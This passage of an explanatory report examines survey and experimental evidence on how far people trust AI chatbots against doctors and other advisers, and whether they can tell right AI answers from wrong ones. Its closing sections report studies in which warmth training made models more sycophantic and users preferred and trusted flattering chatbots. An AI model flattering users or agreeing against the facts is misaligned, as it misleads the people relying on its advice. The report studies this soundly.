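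They didn't necessarily prefer the chatbot, since some will have had a minor complaint that needed no doctor and others couldn't get to one. Among all who used AI for health, the most common major reason was speed (65%). The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (38% among users under 30). Only 18% of all users said a major reason was that they considered AI's information as reliable as a provider's. Many people, then, consult a chatbot before a doctor or when they can't see one. The people Ding and Wang interviewed in China also tended to take what they learned from AI to a doctor.

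### Friends, strangers and scientists

Friends and relatives give advice too. For *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) surveyed 289 people in China and 288 in the US online between September 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated AI and different people from "very untrustworthy" to "very trustworthy".

In both countries, people trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. The Chinese participants trusted chatbots and similar software clearly more than ordinary friends and distant relatives (a Cohen's d of 0.77). The Americans trusted such software about as much as they trusted ordinary friends and distant relatives (0.04). But the Americans' ratings of those friends and relatives were barely correlated with each other, so combining them into one score may not be meaningful.

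This ranking is weak evidence of whose advice people trust. Participants rated how trustworthy AI is in general, not whether they would ask it about a rash or a mortgage. The list included no doctors or other experts, and the researchers' examples of AI with a physical body included robot vacuum cleaners and military robots, which are not advisers. The participants were also young, with average ages of 28 and 29.

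The best international baseline for trust in human experts is *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), which surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale where 3 is neither high nor low and 4 is somewhat high. National averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, so no country had low trust overall. The survey didn't ask about AI, and its fieldwork began the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

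People rated scientists higher for competence (4.02) than for integrity (3.58) or good intentions (3.55). While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, only 56% thought most scientists cared about people's well-being.

The Global Dialogues question about whether an adviser acts in people's interests covers what the public considers one of experts' weaker points. If other experts resemble scientists in this respect, a question about competence would probably show a wider lead over chatbots, unless people also rate chatbots' competence much higher than their motives.

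### Why the published figures disagree

Depending on which survey a journalist picks, the share of people who trust AI can be almost anything.

| Figure | Who answered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | US adults who had used AI for physical health advice (KFF) | Trust AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information |
| 58.3% | Adults in 30 countries (CUNY SPH) | Likely to accept AI-generated health information |
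| 55% | Online participants in 70 countries (Collective Intelligence Project) | Trust AI chatbots |
| 18% | US adults who had not used AI for physical health advice (KFF) | Same as the 69% |
| 18% | US adults who ever get health information from chatbots (Pasquini and colleagues) | Call it extremely or very accurate |
| 13% | UK adults (Academy of Medical Sciences) | Call AI-generated health information trustworthy |

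Much of the disagreement comes from whether respondents use AI. When KFF asked both groups the same question, 69% of users and 18% of non-users said they trusted AI. Since 29% of adults had used AI for physical health advice, the figure for all adults is about a third. All three figures are correct, but a headline that says "Americans trust AI" could be based on any of them. Using AI may raise trust in it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

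Which answers count as trust can matter just as much. In a survey by Pasquini and colleagues, 18% of chatbot users called the information highly accurate and another 58% called it somewhat accurate. Counting both groups would raise the share who trust it from 18% to 76%.

Survey wording changes what people have in mind. "AI" might suggest a military robot or a company's hiring software, while "my chatbot" suggests a tool the person chose and finds useful. The Collective Intelligence Project's reports switch between "AI chatbots" and "their AI chatbots", although people who don't use a chatbot can answer only the first version. Wording matters for human advisers too. In Edelman's survey, 80% trusted "my doctor" but 44% trusted the chief executives of healthcare companies, so human health experts can look much better or worse than AI depending on which ones the researchers choose. The fairest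 comparison would be between a person's own doctor and the chatbot they use.

Another problem is that people who rarely go online are unlikely to join online panels. Edelman acknowledges that in countries with less internet access, its samples tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population. According to World Bank figures in its report, 70% of people in India and 73% in Indonesia use the internet. Weighting the answers by age and region, as CUNY SPH did, can't fully correct for this if internet users differ from other people of the same age and region. *Polling Across Borders*, a comparison of two survey platforms in six countries, found that the share of participants who take surveys very often also varied greatly between countries.

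National averages are hard to compare even with good samples, because people in some countries report more trust in almost everything. Edelman asked whether people trusted business, government, charities and the media to address people's health needs. In the United Arab Emirates, at least 69% trusted each of the four, and in Japan no more than 45% trusted any of them. A high rating for AI in the Emirates may partly reflect this. Comparing AI with other advisers within one country avoids much of the problem, which is another reason to prefer rankings to single ratings.

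Polls by companies with a commercial interest in the results need particular care. In Partovi (2025), *Building trust in healthcare AI*, the medical technology company Philips presents its own survey and describes trust as the key to wider adoption. The answers may still be accurate, but a company that wants to increase adoption has little reason to ask whether people would rather see a doctor.

Some commercial polls also give results that are hard to believe. UserTesting, which sells customer-research software, polled 2,000 Americans and reported that 53% would trust AI to recommend a treatment plan, but only 23% would trust it to diagnose them and 17% to choose their diet. It would be odd to trust AI to recommend treatment for an illness but not to choose a diet. The published list also includes no human alternative for comparison.

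A 2026 survey of more than 140 countries, which the polling company Gallup is running in partnership with Microsoft, may provide better data. Lau and Nugroho describe it in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. They point out that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI yet exist, and that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another. Microsoft sells AI, so the questions are worth checking, but asking them the same way everywhere would remove one source of disagreement.

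### Which ranking holds up?

People trust their own doctor or other health professional more than AI for health information, and this is the ranking that holds up despite these problems. The evidence is strongest for the US, where Pasquini and colleagues used a representative sample and asked about accuracy. Respondents rated only the sources they use, which should have favoured chatbots by leaving out sceptics who avoid them, but doctors still had a large lead. The UK poll found the same order with a different question.

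The same ranking is likely elsewhere, but less certain. Doctors came first in Edelman's question about influence across 13 countries, and family doctors ranked above chatbots even among the heavy AI users in the Global Dialogues. But both results are international averages, so the order could be reversed in an individual country. China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan are the most useful countries to check because many people there said they would accept health information from AI.

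The evidence that people rank chatbots above elected officials and faith leaders covers only Global Dialogues participants, and only the question of whose interests an adviser serves. Whether people rank AI above their friends depends on the question. People in China and the US rated AI as at least as trustworthy in general as ordinary friends, but in Edelman's survey, friends and family had influenced more than twice as many people's health decisions as AI had. None of these surveys compares AI with lawyers or financial advisers.

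## Is public trust higher where AI is more accurate?

To test whether public trust in AI follows its accuracy, researchers need to measure both, across years, countries, people or tasks where accuracy differs. Surveys that rank AI against doctors and politicians measure how much people trust it but not how often it is right, and the same is true of the largest international surveys. The accuracy data has to come from elsewhere, often from tests that AI developers run on their own models, so the comparisons are rough.

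### Trust fell while models improved

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG have surveyed trust in AI repeatedly. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seventeen of those countries had also taken part in 2022. The 2022 survey came before the release of ChatGPT, and the latest ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The polling company Ipsos has asked related questions every year since 2022, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, tracks the answers.

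| Share of people who | Survey | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | Melbourne-KPMG | 63% | – | 56% | – |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | Melbourne-KPMG | 52% | – | 43% | – |
| Say AI's benefits outweigh its risks | Melbourne-KPMG | 50% | – | 41% | – |
| Are worried about AI | Melbourne-KPMG | 49% | – | 62% | – |
| Say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
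| Say AI products make them nervous | Ipsos | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Trust AI not to discriminate | Ipsos | – | 56% | 54% | 55% |

Over the same years, LLMs became much more accurate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reports scores on MMLU, a fixed set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine. GPT-3.5 answered 70.0% of them correctly, and GPT-4 answered 86.4%. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, between the two Melbourne-KPMG surveys. The error rate on the same questions more than halved, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell by nine percentage points.

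Nobody who answered in 2022 had used ChatGPT, so the two groups probably had different systems in mind. The fall in trust therefore doesn't show that people trusted AI less because they saw it improve. "Trustworthy" also covered safety and ethics, not just ability. In the latest survey, 65% of people across the 47 countries thought AI gave accurate and reliable output, but only 52% thought it was safe and ethical. Trust could have fallen because people worried more about privacy, even if they thought the answers had improved.

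Average willingness to rely on AI also changed little, falling from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, but it changed far more in some countries. In Japan, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%.

The two survey series show opposite trends in opinion of AI's benefits. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell by nine points in the Melbourne-KPMG surveys, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by three points in the Ipsos surveys. The Melbourne-KPMG surveys asked people to weigh the benefits and risks to themselves, while Ipsos asked whether they agreed with a statement about products and services. Ipsos also changed its list of countries over time. Worry or nervousness increased greatly in both series, so that result is better supported than any claim that trust generally rose or fell.

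Trust may have fallen as accuracy rose because people used AI more and so saw more mistakes. Someone who asks 10 questions of a system that is wrong 30% of the time gets about three wrong answers. If they later ask 40 questions of a system that is wrong 14% of the time, they get five or six. In the latest Melbourne-KPMG survey, 54% of people said they had experienced or observed inaccurate results from AI. It is unknown whether those experiences caused the fall in trust.

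Use did rise in the 17 countries surveyed twice, where the share of employees who used AI at work went from 54% to 67%. AP-NORC (2026), a US polling centre, found that daily chatbot use among adults rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while scepticism about AI continued. In Gillespie and colleagues' workplace results, two-thirds of employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. That makes it hard to accept their suggestion that people have learned what AI can and can't do and now rely on it more thoughtfully.

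Many people may also have underestimated how fast AI was improving. Stanford HAI describes a study that compared the public's predictions about AI with those of specialists. On questions about capability, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time, and when they differed, the public usually expected slower progress. People who expect slow progress may keep judging AI by an older model, though a forecast doesn't measure current accuracy.

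### Trust and accuracy across languages

In the latest Melbourne-KPMG survey, willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. It was 57% across the emerging economies and 39% across the advanced ones.

LLMs are often less accurate in languages that have less written material for them to learn from. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on machine translations of the MMLU questions into 26 languages. GPT-4 got 85.5% right in English but 62.0% in Telugu, a major language of southern India. Some of that difference could come from translation errors.

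The table sets some of those scores beside trust in countries where the language is widely used.

| Language | GPT-4's score in 2023 | Country | Willing to trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.5% | Nigeria | 79% |
| English | 85.5% | United States | 41% |
| German | 83.7% | Germany | 32% |
| Mandarin | 80.1% | China | 68% |
| Arabic | 80.0% | Egypt | 71% |
| Japanese | 79.9% | Japan | 28% |

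AI's accuracy in different languages can't account for some large gaps in trust between countries. GPT-4 was about equally accurate in Mandarin, Arabic and Japanese, but trust was more than twice as high in China and Egypt as in Japan. Trust also differed by 38 points between Nigeria and the United States, even though English is widely used in both.

These figures are not enough to show whether trust follows accuracy across countries, though. Six countries are too few, and GPT-4 was an old model by the time of the survey. Many people in China use Chinese chatbots, and many people in Nigeria speak Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo at home. The survey also asked about AI in general, in healthcare and in hiring, as well as about chatbots. A fair test would measure how much people in each country trust the AI systems they use, and how accurately those systems answer the questions people ask, in the language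 they ask them in.

The national trust figures are also limited because online survey samples often don't represent the whole population. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian participants in the Melbourne-KPMG survey were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall, although the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap, under four points compared with 18 in the Melbourne-KPMG survey. It covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. About 46% of patients in the Global South had much or very much trust in AI to give reliable information about their health, compared with 43% in the Global North. However, the two surveys used different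 questions and groups of countries, and these patients weren't a representative sample either.

### Why country averages can't show how people reason

Even a strong correlation across countries between trust in AI and its accuracy wouldn't show that individuals base their trust on accuracy, as the invented example below illustrates. Each country has two groups of equal size, whose chatbots differ in accuracy.

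| | Chatbot is right | People who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, first group | 60% | 70% |
| Country A, second group | 80% | 80% |
| Country B, first group | 80% | 30% |
| Country B, second group | 90% | 40% |

Within each country, the people with the more accurate chatbot trust it more. But average accuracy is 70% and average trust is 75% in Country A, compared with 85% and 35% in Country B. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that accuracy lowers trust. Trust and accuracy could also rise together across countries even if nobody had noticed how accurate their chatbot was, and someone who saw only those averages would wrongly conclude that accuracy raises trust.

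In the patient survey, Busch and colleagues estimated that differences between hospitals accounted for about 22% of the variation in answers. Most of the variation was among patients at the same hospital, which a national average would not show.

Countries also differ in ways that could affect trust in AI but not its accuracy. Where doctors are scarce or expensive, people may compare a chatbot with no advice rather than with a doctor. They may welcome it even if it makes more mistakes than they would accept from a doctor. The trust surveys don't measure this directly.

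Confidence in institutions is another possible cause. Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of trust in AI and found that the strongest predictor was belief in adequate safeguards, together with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Its standardised weight was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey, perhaps partly because some of the questions overlap. For example, the researchers asked people whether there were enough safeguards to make them feel comfortable with the use of AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it. The model also can't show whether this confidence leads to trust or the reverse, since people who already trust AI may see less need for new laws.

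Optimism was also higher in emerging economies, where 82% of people felt at least moderately optimistic about AI, compared with 61% in advanced economies. In some surveys, younger people were more willing to trust AI, with 51% of those aged 18 to 34 willing to do so, compared with 38% of those aged 55 or over. The gap was wider by income. Trust was 69% among people who reported high incomes and 32% among those who reported low ones.

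People's own experience with AI may also affect trust. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a survey of 11,259 people in 12 countries. Positive experiences and a feeling of connection with the AI were associated with trust in every country, while the link between perceived competence and trust varied more by country. A chatbot can be pleasant to use and still give wrong answers, so the link between good experiences and trust doesn't necessarily mean that people trust accurate AI more.

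### Do people who know more about AI trust it more?

In surveys, people who rate their own knowledge of AI more highly usually trust it more. Among the hospital patients, 77% of those who called themselves AI experts had much or very much confidence that AI could improve healthcare, compared with 36% of those who said they knew nothing about it. In the Melbourne-KPMG survey, 60% of people with some training in AI were willing to trust it, compared with 37% of people without any.

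*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. The paper compared countries and then reported six further studies, which tested what people knew about AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge.

The researchers attribute this to a sense of magic. When a machine does something that seems to require human qualities, people who don't know how it works are more likely to feel awe, which makes them want to use it. The link between knowing less about AI and wanting to use it was weaker for tasks that didn't seem to require such qualities. Differences in how capable people thought AI was didn't explain the link.

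Both sets of results can be right, partly because they measure different kinds of knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed about AI without knowing how an LLM produces its answers. Self-ratings therefore also reflect confidence and familiarity, and people who like AI have more reason to become familiar with it. Many self-described experts in the patient survey may also have had a professional stake in AI, because the questionnaire gave being involved in developing AI as its example of expertise.

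The two results are compatible even if self-rated and tested knowledge are closely related. Suppose self-rated knowledge has a correlation of a with a person's attitude to AI, and tested knowledge has a correlation of b. The correlation between the two kinds of knowledge can then be as high as

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If one measure's correlation with people's attitudes (a) is 0.3 and the other's (b) is −0.2, the correlation between the two measures can be as high as about 0.87. People who do well on the test could therefore also tend to rate themselves highly, even if the two measures have opposite relationships with attitudes.

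The studies also measure different attitudes. People can want to use AI without trusting it much, and someone who understands LLMs well can think they are accurate but see no use for one.

Gillespie and colleagues included a small factual test, which asked whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. People in emerging economies answered correctly 70% of the time, compared with 61% in advanced economies. All three technologies use AI, so a person who said yes to everything would get full marks. This makes the test a poor measure of whether people understand how AI works or where it fails, and weak evidence against the country comparison by Tully and colleagues.

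We can't tell from any of these studies whether people who use more accurate AI trust it more, because the studies measured how much people know about AI rather than how accurate their AI is. One person may ask the best available model about common illnesses, while another asks a weaker model about rare ones. To compare them, researchers would have to record which system each person uses and how often it answers that person's questions correctly.

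### What sicker patients think

If trust followed accuracy, people would be more cautious about AI where it makes more mistakes. Busch and colleagues found that sicker patients were more cautious about it, but the survey can't show whether accuracy was the reason.

Of the patients who described their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. The sicker group was also about half as likely to trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision (26% compared with 50%). Only about 200 patients were in very poor health, but views became more positive at each better level of health, so the pattern doesn't depend on that group alone.

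Seriously ill people's caution about AI could be sensible if AI does worse on complicated cases. It could also reflect how much they have to lose from a mistake. Busch and colleagues suggest it might instead come from depression, which is more common among people with chronic illness, or from bad experiences such as earlier misdiagnoses. Either could lower trust in any new treatment, however accurate it was.

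Patients who used more kinds of device each week, such as laptops and smartwatches, viewed AI in medicine more positively. Each additional kind of device was associated with 17% higher odds of a more favourable answer. Age and education were not clearly linked to patients' general view of AI, unlike in the Melbourne-KPMG survey.

One result about knowledge of AI looks wrong. According to the paper, 91% of self-described experts would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 36% of people with no knowledge of AI. But in the paper's statistical model, the experts' odds of trusting it are only about twice those of the other group, which would imply a figure nearer 54% for experts. Adjusting for differences between hospitals could explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it.

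In other questions, patients had to assume a certain level of accuracy. When an AI was about as accurate as doctors, 73% wanted the AI and doctors to diagnose together with the doctor deciding, 7% wanted doctors to work alone and 4% wanted the AI to work alone. If patients cared only about accuracy, they would have no reason to prefer a doctor working alone to an AI working alone, or the reverse. They may have expected the two together to catch more mistakes, but that doesn't explain why so many wanted the doctor to make the final decision.

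Seventy percent of patients also chose an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose reasoning they could follow over a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. The question didn't say how large the difference in accuracy was, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy patients would give up for an explanation. Someone might accept one extra mistake in a thousand diagnoses but not one in ten.

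### Do people know which tasks AI does well?

People who favour AI for some tasks and humans for others often choose the adviser that seems more capable, so their trust follows accuracy only if they judge capability correctly. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) tested such beliefs in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors*. They asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany how many mistakes algorithms make when predicting loan defaults, reoffending, job suitability and health behaviour.

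Most people underestimated the algorithms' error rates, and the rates people would accept were even lower than their estimates. Learning the true rates would therefore give them more reason to reject the algorithms if their standards stayed the same. People didn't consistently expect algorithms to make more or fewer errors than human experts.

The study compared people's beliefs about accuracy with measured accuracy, and found that people trusted these systems too much. It doesn't show whether people can correctly rank tasks by how accurate algorithms are at them. A person could underestimate the errors in both credit scoring and predictions of reoffending but still know which has more. The study also predates ChatGPT and covered algorithms that make predictions about people, so it provides little evidence about how often people expect a chatbot to be wrong about medicine or law.

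More recent surveys measure how much people trust different uses of AI, but don't compare that trust with the AI's performance. In the Melbourne-KPMG survey, healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries. Overall, 52% of people were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 44% for tools that generate text or images and 42% for AI in human resources. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this is because people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and treatment, and because their trust in medical professionals carries over to the AI. If so, people could trust healthcare AI most even if it were no more accurate than other kinds.

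Hospital patients trusted AI to a similar degree across medical tasks. About 44% had much or very much trust in it to give reliable health information, the same share trusted it to be accurate about their diagnosis, and 42% trusted it to be accurate about their response to treatment. Giving general health information is very different from predicting how one patient will respond to treatment, so the similar answers suggest that many patients were expressing a general view of medical AI rather than estimating how well it does each task.

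Americans are more hopeful about AI in some broad areas of life than in others. In 2024 surveys reported by Stanford HAI, the public and AI researchers said whether AI would have a positive effect on each of ten areas over the next 20 years. The public was less hopeful than the researchers about every area, but the two groups ranked the areas in almost the same order, with a correlation of about 0.9. Medical care came first for both, with 44% of the public and 84% of the researchers expecting a positive effect. Elections and news came near the bottom for both.

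The public's ranking may therefore be fairly well informed, but its agreement with AI researchers doesn't show that it is correct. The researchers are assessing their own field, and an accurate system can still do harm. For example, an AI may be very good at writing persuasive campaign messages, which is one reason to expect it to be bad for elections.

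## Can people tell a right AI answer from a wrong one?

Someone who knows which tasks an AI does well still has to decide whether to accept each answer. If a chatbot is right about medicine nine times out of ten, the wrong answer may look just like the other nine. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to test whether people notice such errors. Participants solved reasoning puzzles, most of them with access to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

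### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

The seven puzzles came from a test in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and they opened it for just over half of the puzzles.

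The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 participants. Those who opened the chatbot followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The gap of 13 percentage points suggests that they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not much.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures understate the effect of reading its answers, because they include puzzles for which participants never opened the chatbot. If having it available made no difference unless people opened it, reading a right answer raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points and reading a wrong one lowered it by about 27. Overall, people with the chatbot solved slightly more puzzles than people without it, even though it was wrong about half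 the time.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65% to 77%, and confidence didn't clearly fall among those who got more wrong answers from it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related finding, that AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

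Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across the three experiments, people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

The data don't fully support the name, because people can think about a wrong answer and still accept it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. It's unclear which ones, because nobody recorded an answer before opening the chatbot. But people did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none, so it must have led some of them to abandon a right answer or kept them from looking for one.

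### Who resisted the wrong answers?

In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. Each additional standard deviation in score lowered the odds by about three-quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, mainly because they used it less. Once they had opened it, they followed wrong answers about as often as anyone else.

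By contrast, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, with the odds about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. They rated their trust after the puzzles, though, so following the chatbot may have raised it.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. When the chatbot was right, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% under the limit, more than people without it solved with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they solved only 12.1%. The limit didn't clearly change how well people told right answers from wrong ones. They did this poorly even with unlimited time, following 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones.

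The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they read, compared with 20.0% among the other participants, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Because the experiment combined pay with feedback, it's unclear which helped.

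| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles whether or not they had help. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still scored about 19 points lower than when working alone, compared with a drop of 12 points in the other group. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback made bad advice less harmful.

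### What the model knows and what readers believe

An LLM's computations often contain some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of that confidence readers pick up. They showed 301 people questions, each with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

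The table gives discrimination scores, which show how often a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one (50% is guessing).

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was a much better indicator of which answers were right. Readers who thought they knew a subject well did no better than those who didn't.

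To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Readers' confidence in GPT-3.5's answers was off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. Part of this error may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who assumed that a chatbot is usually right would look badly overconfident on these questions, even if that assumption worked well in daily life. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a reader who is too confident in every answer can still be more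 confident in the right ones.

Readers were least confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate.

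### When is it best to accept everything?

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a user accepts 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, roughly the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 837 | 80 | 917 |
| Rejected | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 917 answers the user accepted, 837 (91.3%) were right. If the user had accepted every answer, 90% would have been right, so checking them added little accuracy. About three-quarters of the answers the user rejected were also right.

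If the user replaces the rejected answers with their own, the result is worse than accepting every AI answer. Each question has only one right answer, so replacing the 63 right answers they rejected with different ones makes all 63 wrong. Even if they correct all 20 of the wrong answers they rejected, they finish with 857 right instead of 900.

More generally, let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, r the share of right answers the user rejects, and c the share of wrong answers the user replaces with right ones. Overriding the model improves accuracy only if

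c / r > p / (1 − p)

If a model is right 90% of the time, a user's scrutiny improves accuracy only if they correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right ones. In the example, c is at most 0.20 and r is 0.07, so the ratio is at most about 2.9, which would be enough only if the model were right less than about 74% of the time. At 99% accuracy the ratio would have to exceed 99, so scrutiny that improves accuracy with a weak model can reduce it with a strong one.

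In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants agreed with the LLM on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. On the rest, they were right 33% of the time and the LLM was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. Shaw, interviewed in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, likewise says that cognitive surrender can be adaptive because it can make people faster and more accurate.

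Accepting everything gives the most right answers, but it also means accepting all 100 wrong ones, and a single mistake about a drug dose can outweigh hundreds of good answers about minor ailments. Users can also have an answer checked instead of replacing it with their own. Suppose a doctor's check always finds the truth. It is worth paying for if

chance the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of the check

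In the example, 24% of the rejected answers are wrong, so they are worth checking if an error would be more than about four times as bad as having to check. Of the accepted answers, 8.7% are wrong, so they are worth checking if an error would be more than about 11 times as bad as having to check. Answers about a mild cold may not be worth checking at all. For chest pain, an error can be far worse than having to visit a doctor 11 times, so even the answers that look right are worth checking.

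### Length, tone and warmth

Readers who can't judge whether an answer is right have to rely on other cues. Lay people rated even inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' replies, probably in part because the text read well. To test the effect of length, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short ones, or only a statement of how sure they were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

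People had more confidence in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score, which measures that ability, was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence.

Companies may be training chatbots to write long, detailed explanations, because they adjust LLMs using people's choices between alternative answers, and people tend to prefer such explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why explanations sound more certain than the model's confidence warrants, but they didn't test it.

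A friendly tone can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.030), the result Yazan and colleagues emphasise. It increased agreement with right answers almost as much, though that effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with answers in general, not worse at spotting errors. It had no clear effect on how many questions they got right.

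Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. They were not detectably more or less likely to look when the chatbot was wrong. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less, which helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

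People were much more likely to reject an answer if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. But this belief reduced agreement with right answers nearly as much as with wrong ones, so it was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Visiting ordinary web pages didn't predict accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which search results are confusing. A quick search may work better in everyday use.

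In that experiment the warm and neutral answers contained the same facts, but in real systems a warmer tone may come with lower accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic. The researchers instructed the model to preserve all factual details when adding warmth, so they hadn't asked for the loss of reliability. If this holds for commercial chatbots, a warm tone would be a reason for slightly more caution.

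### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them, even when disagreement would be more useful. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

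*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many people may therefore know that they are choosing an AI for its company rather than its advice.

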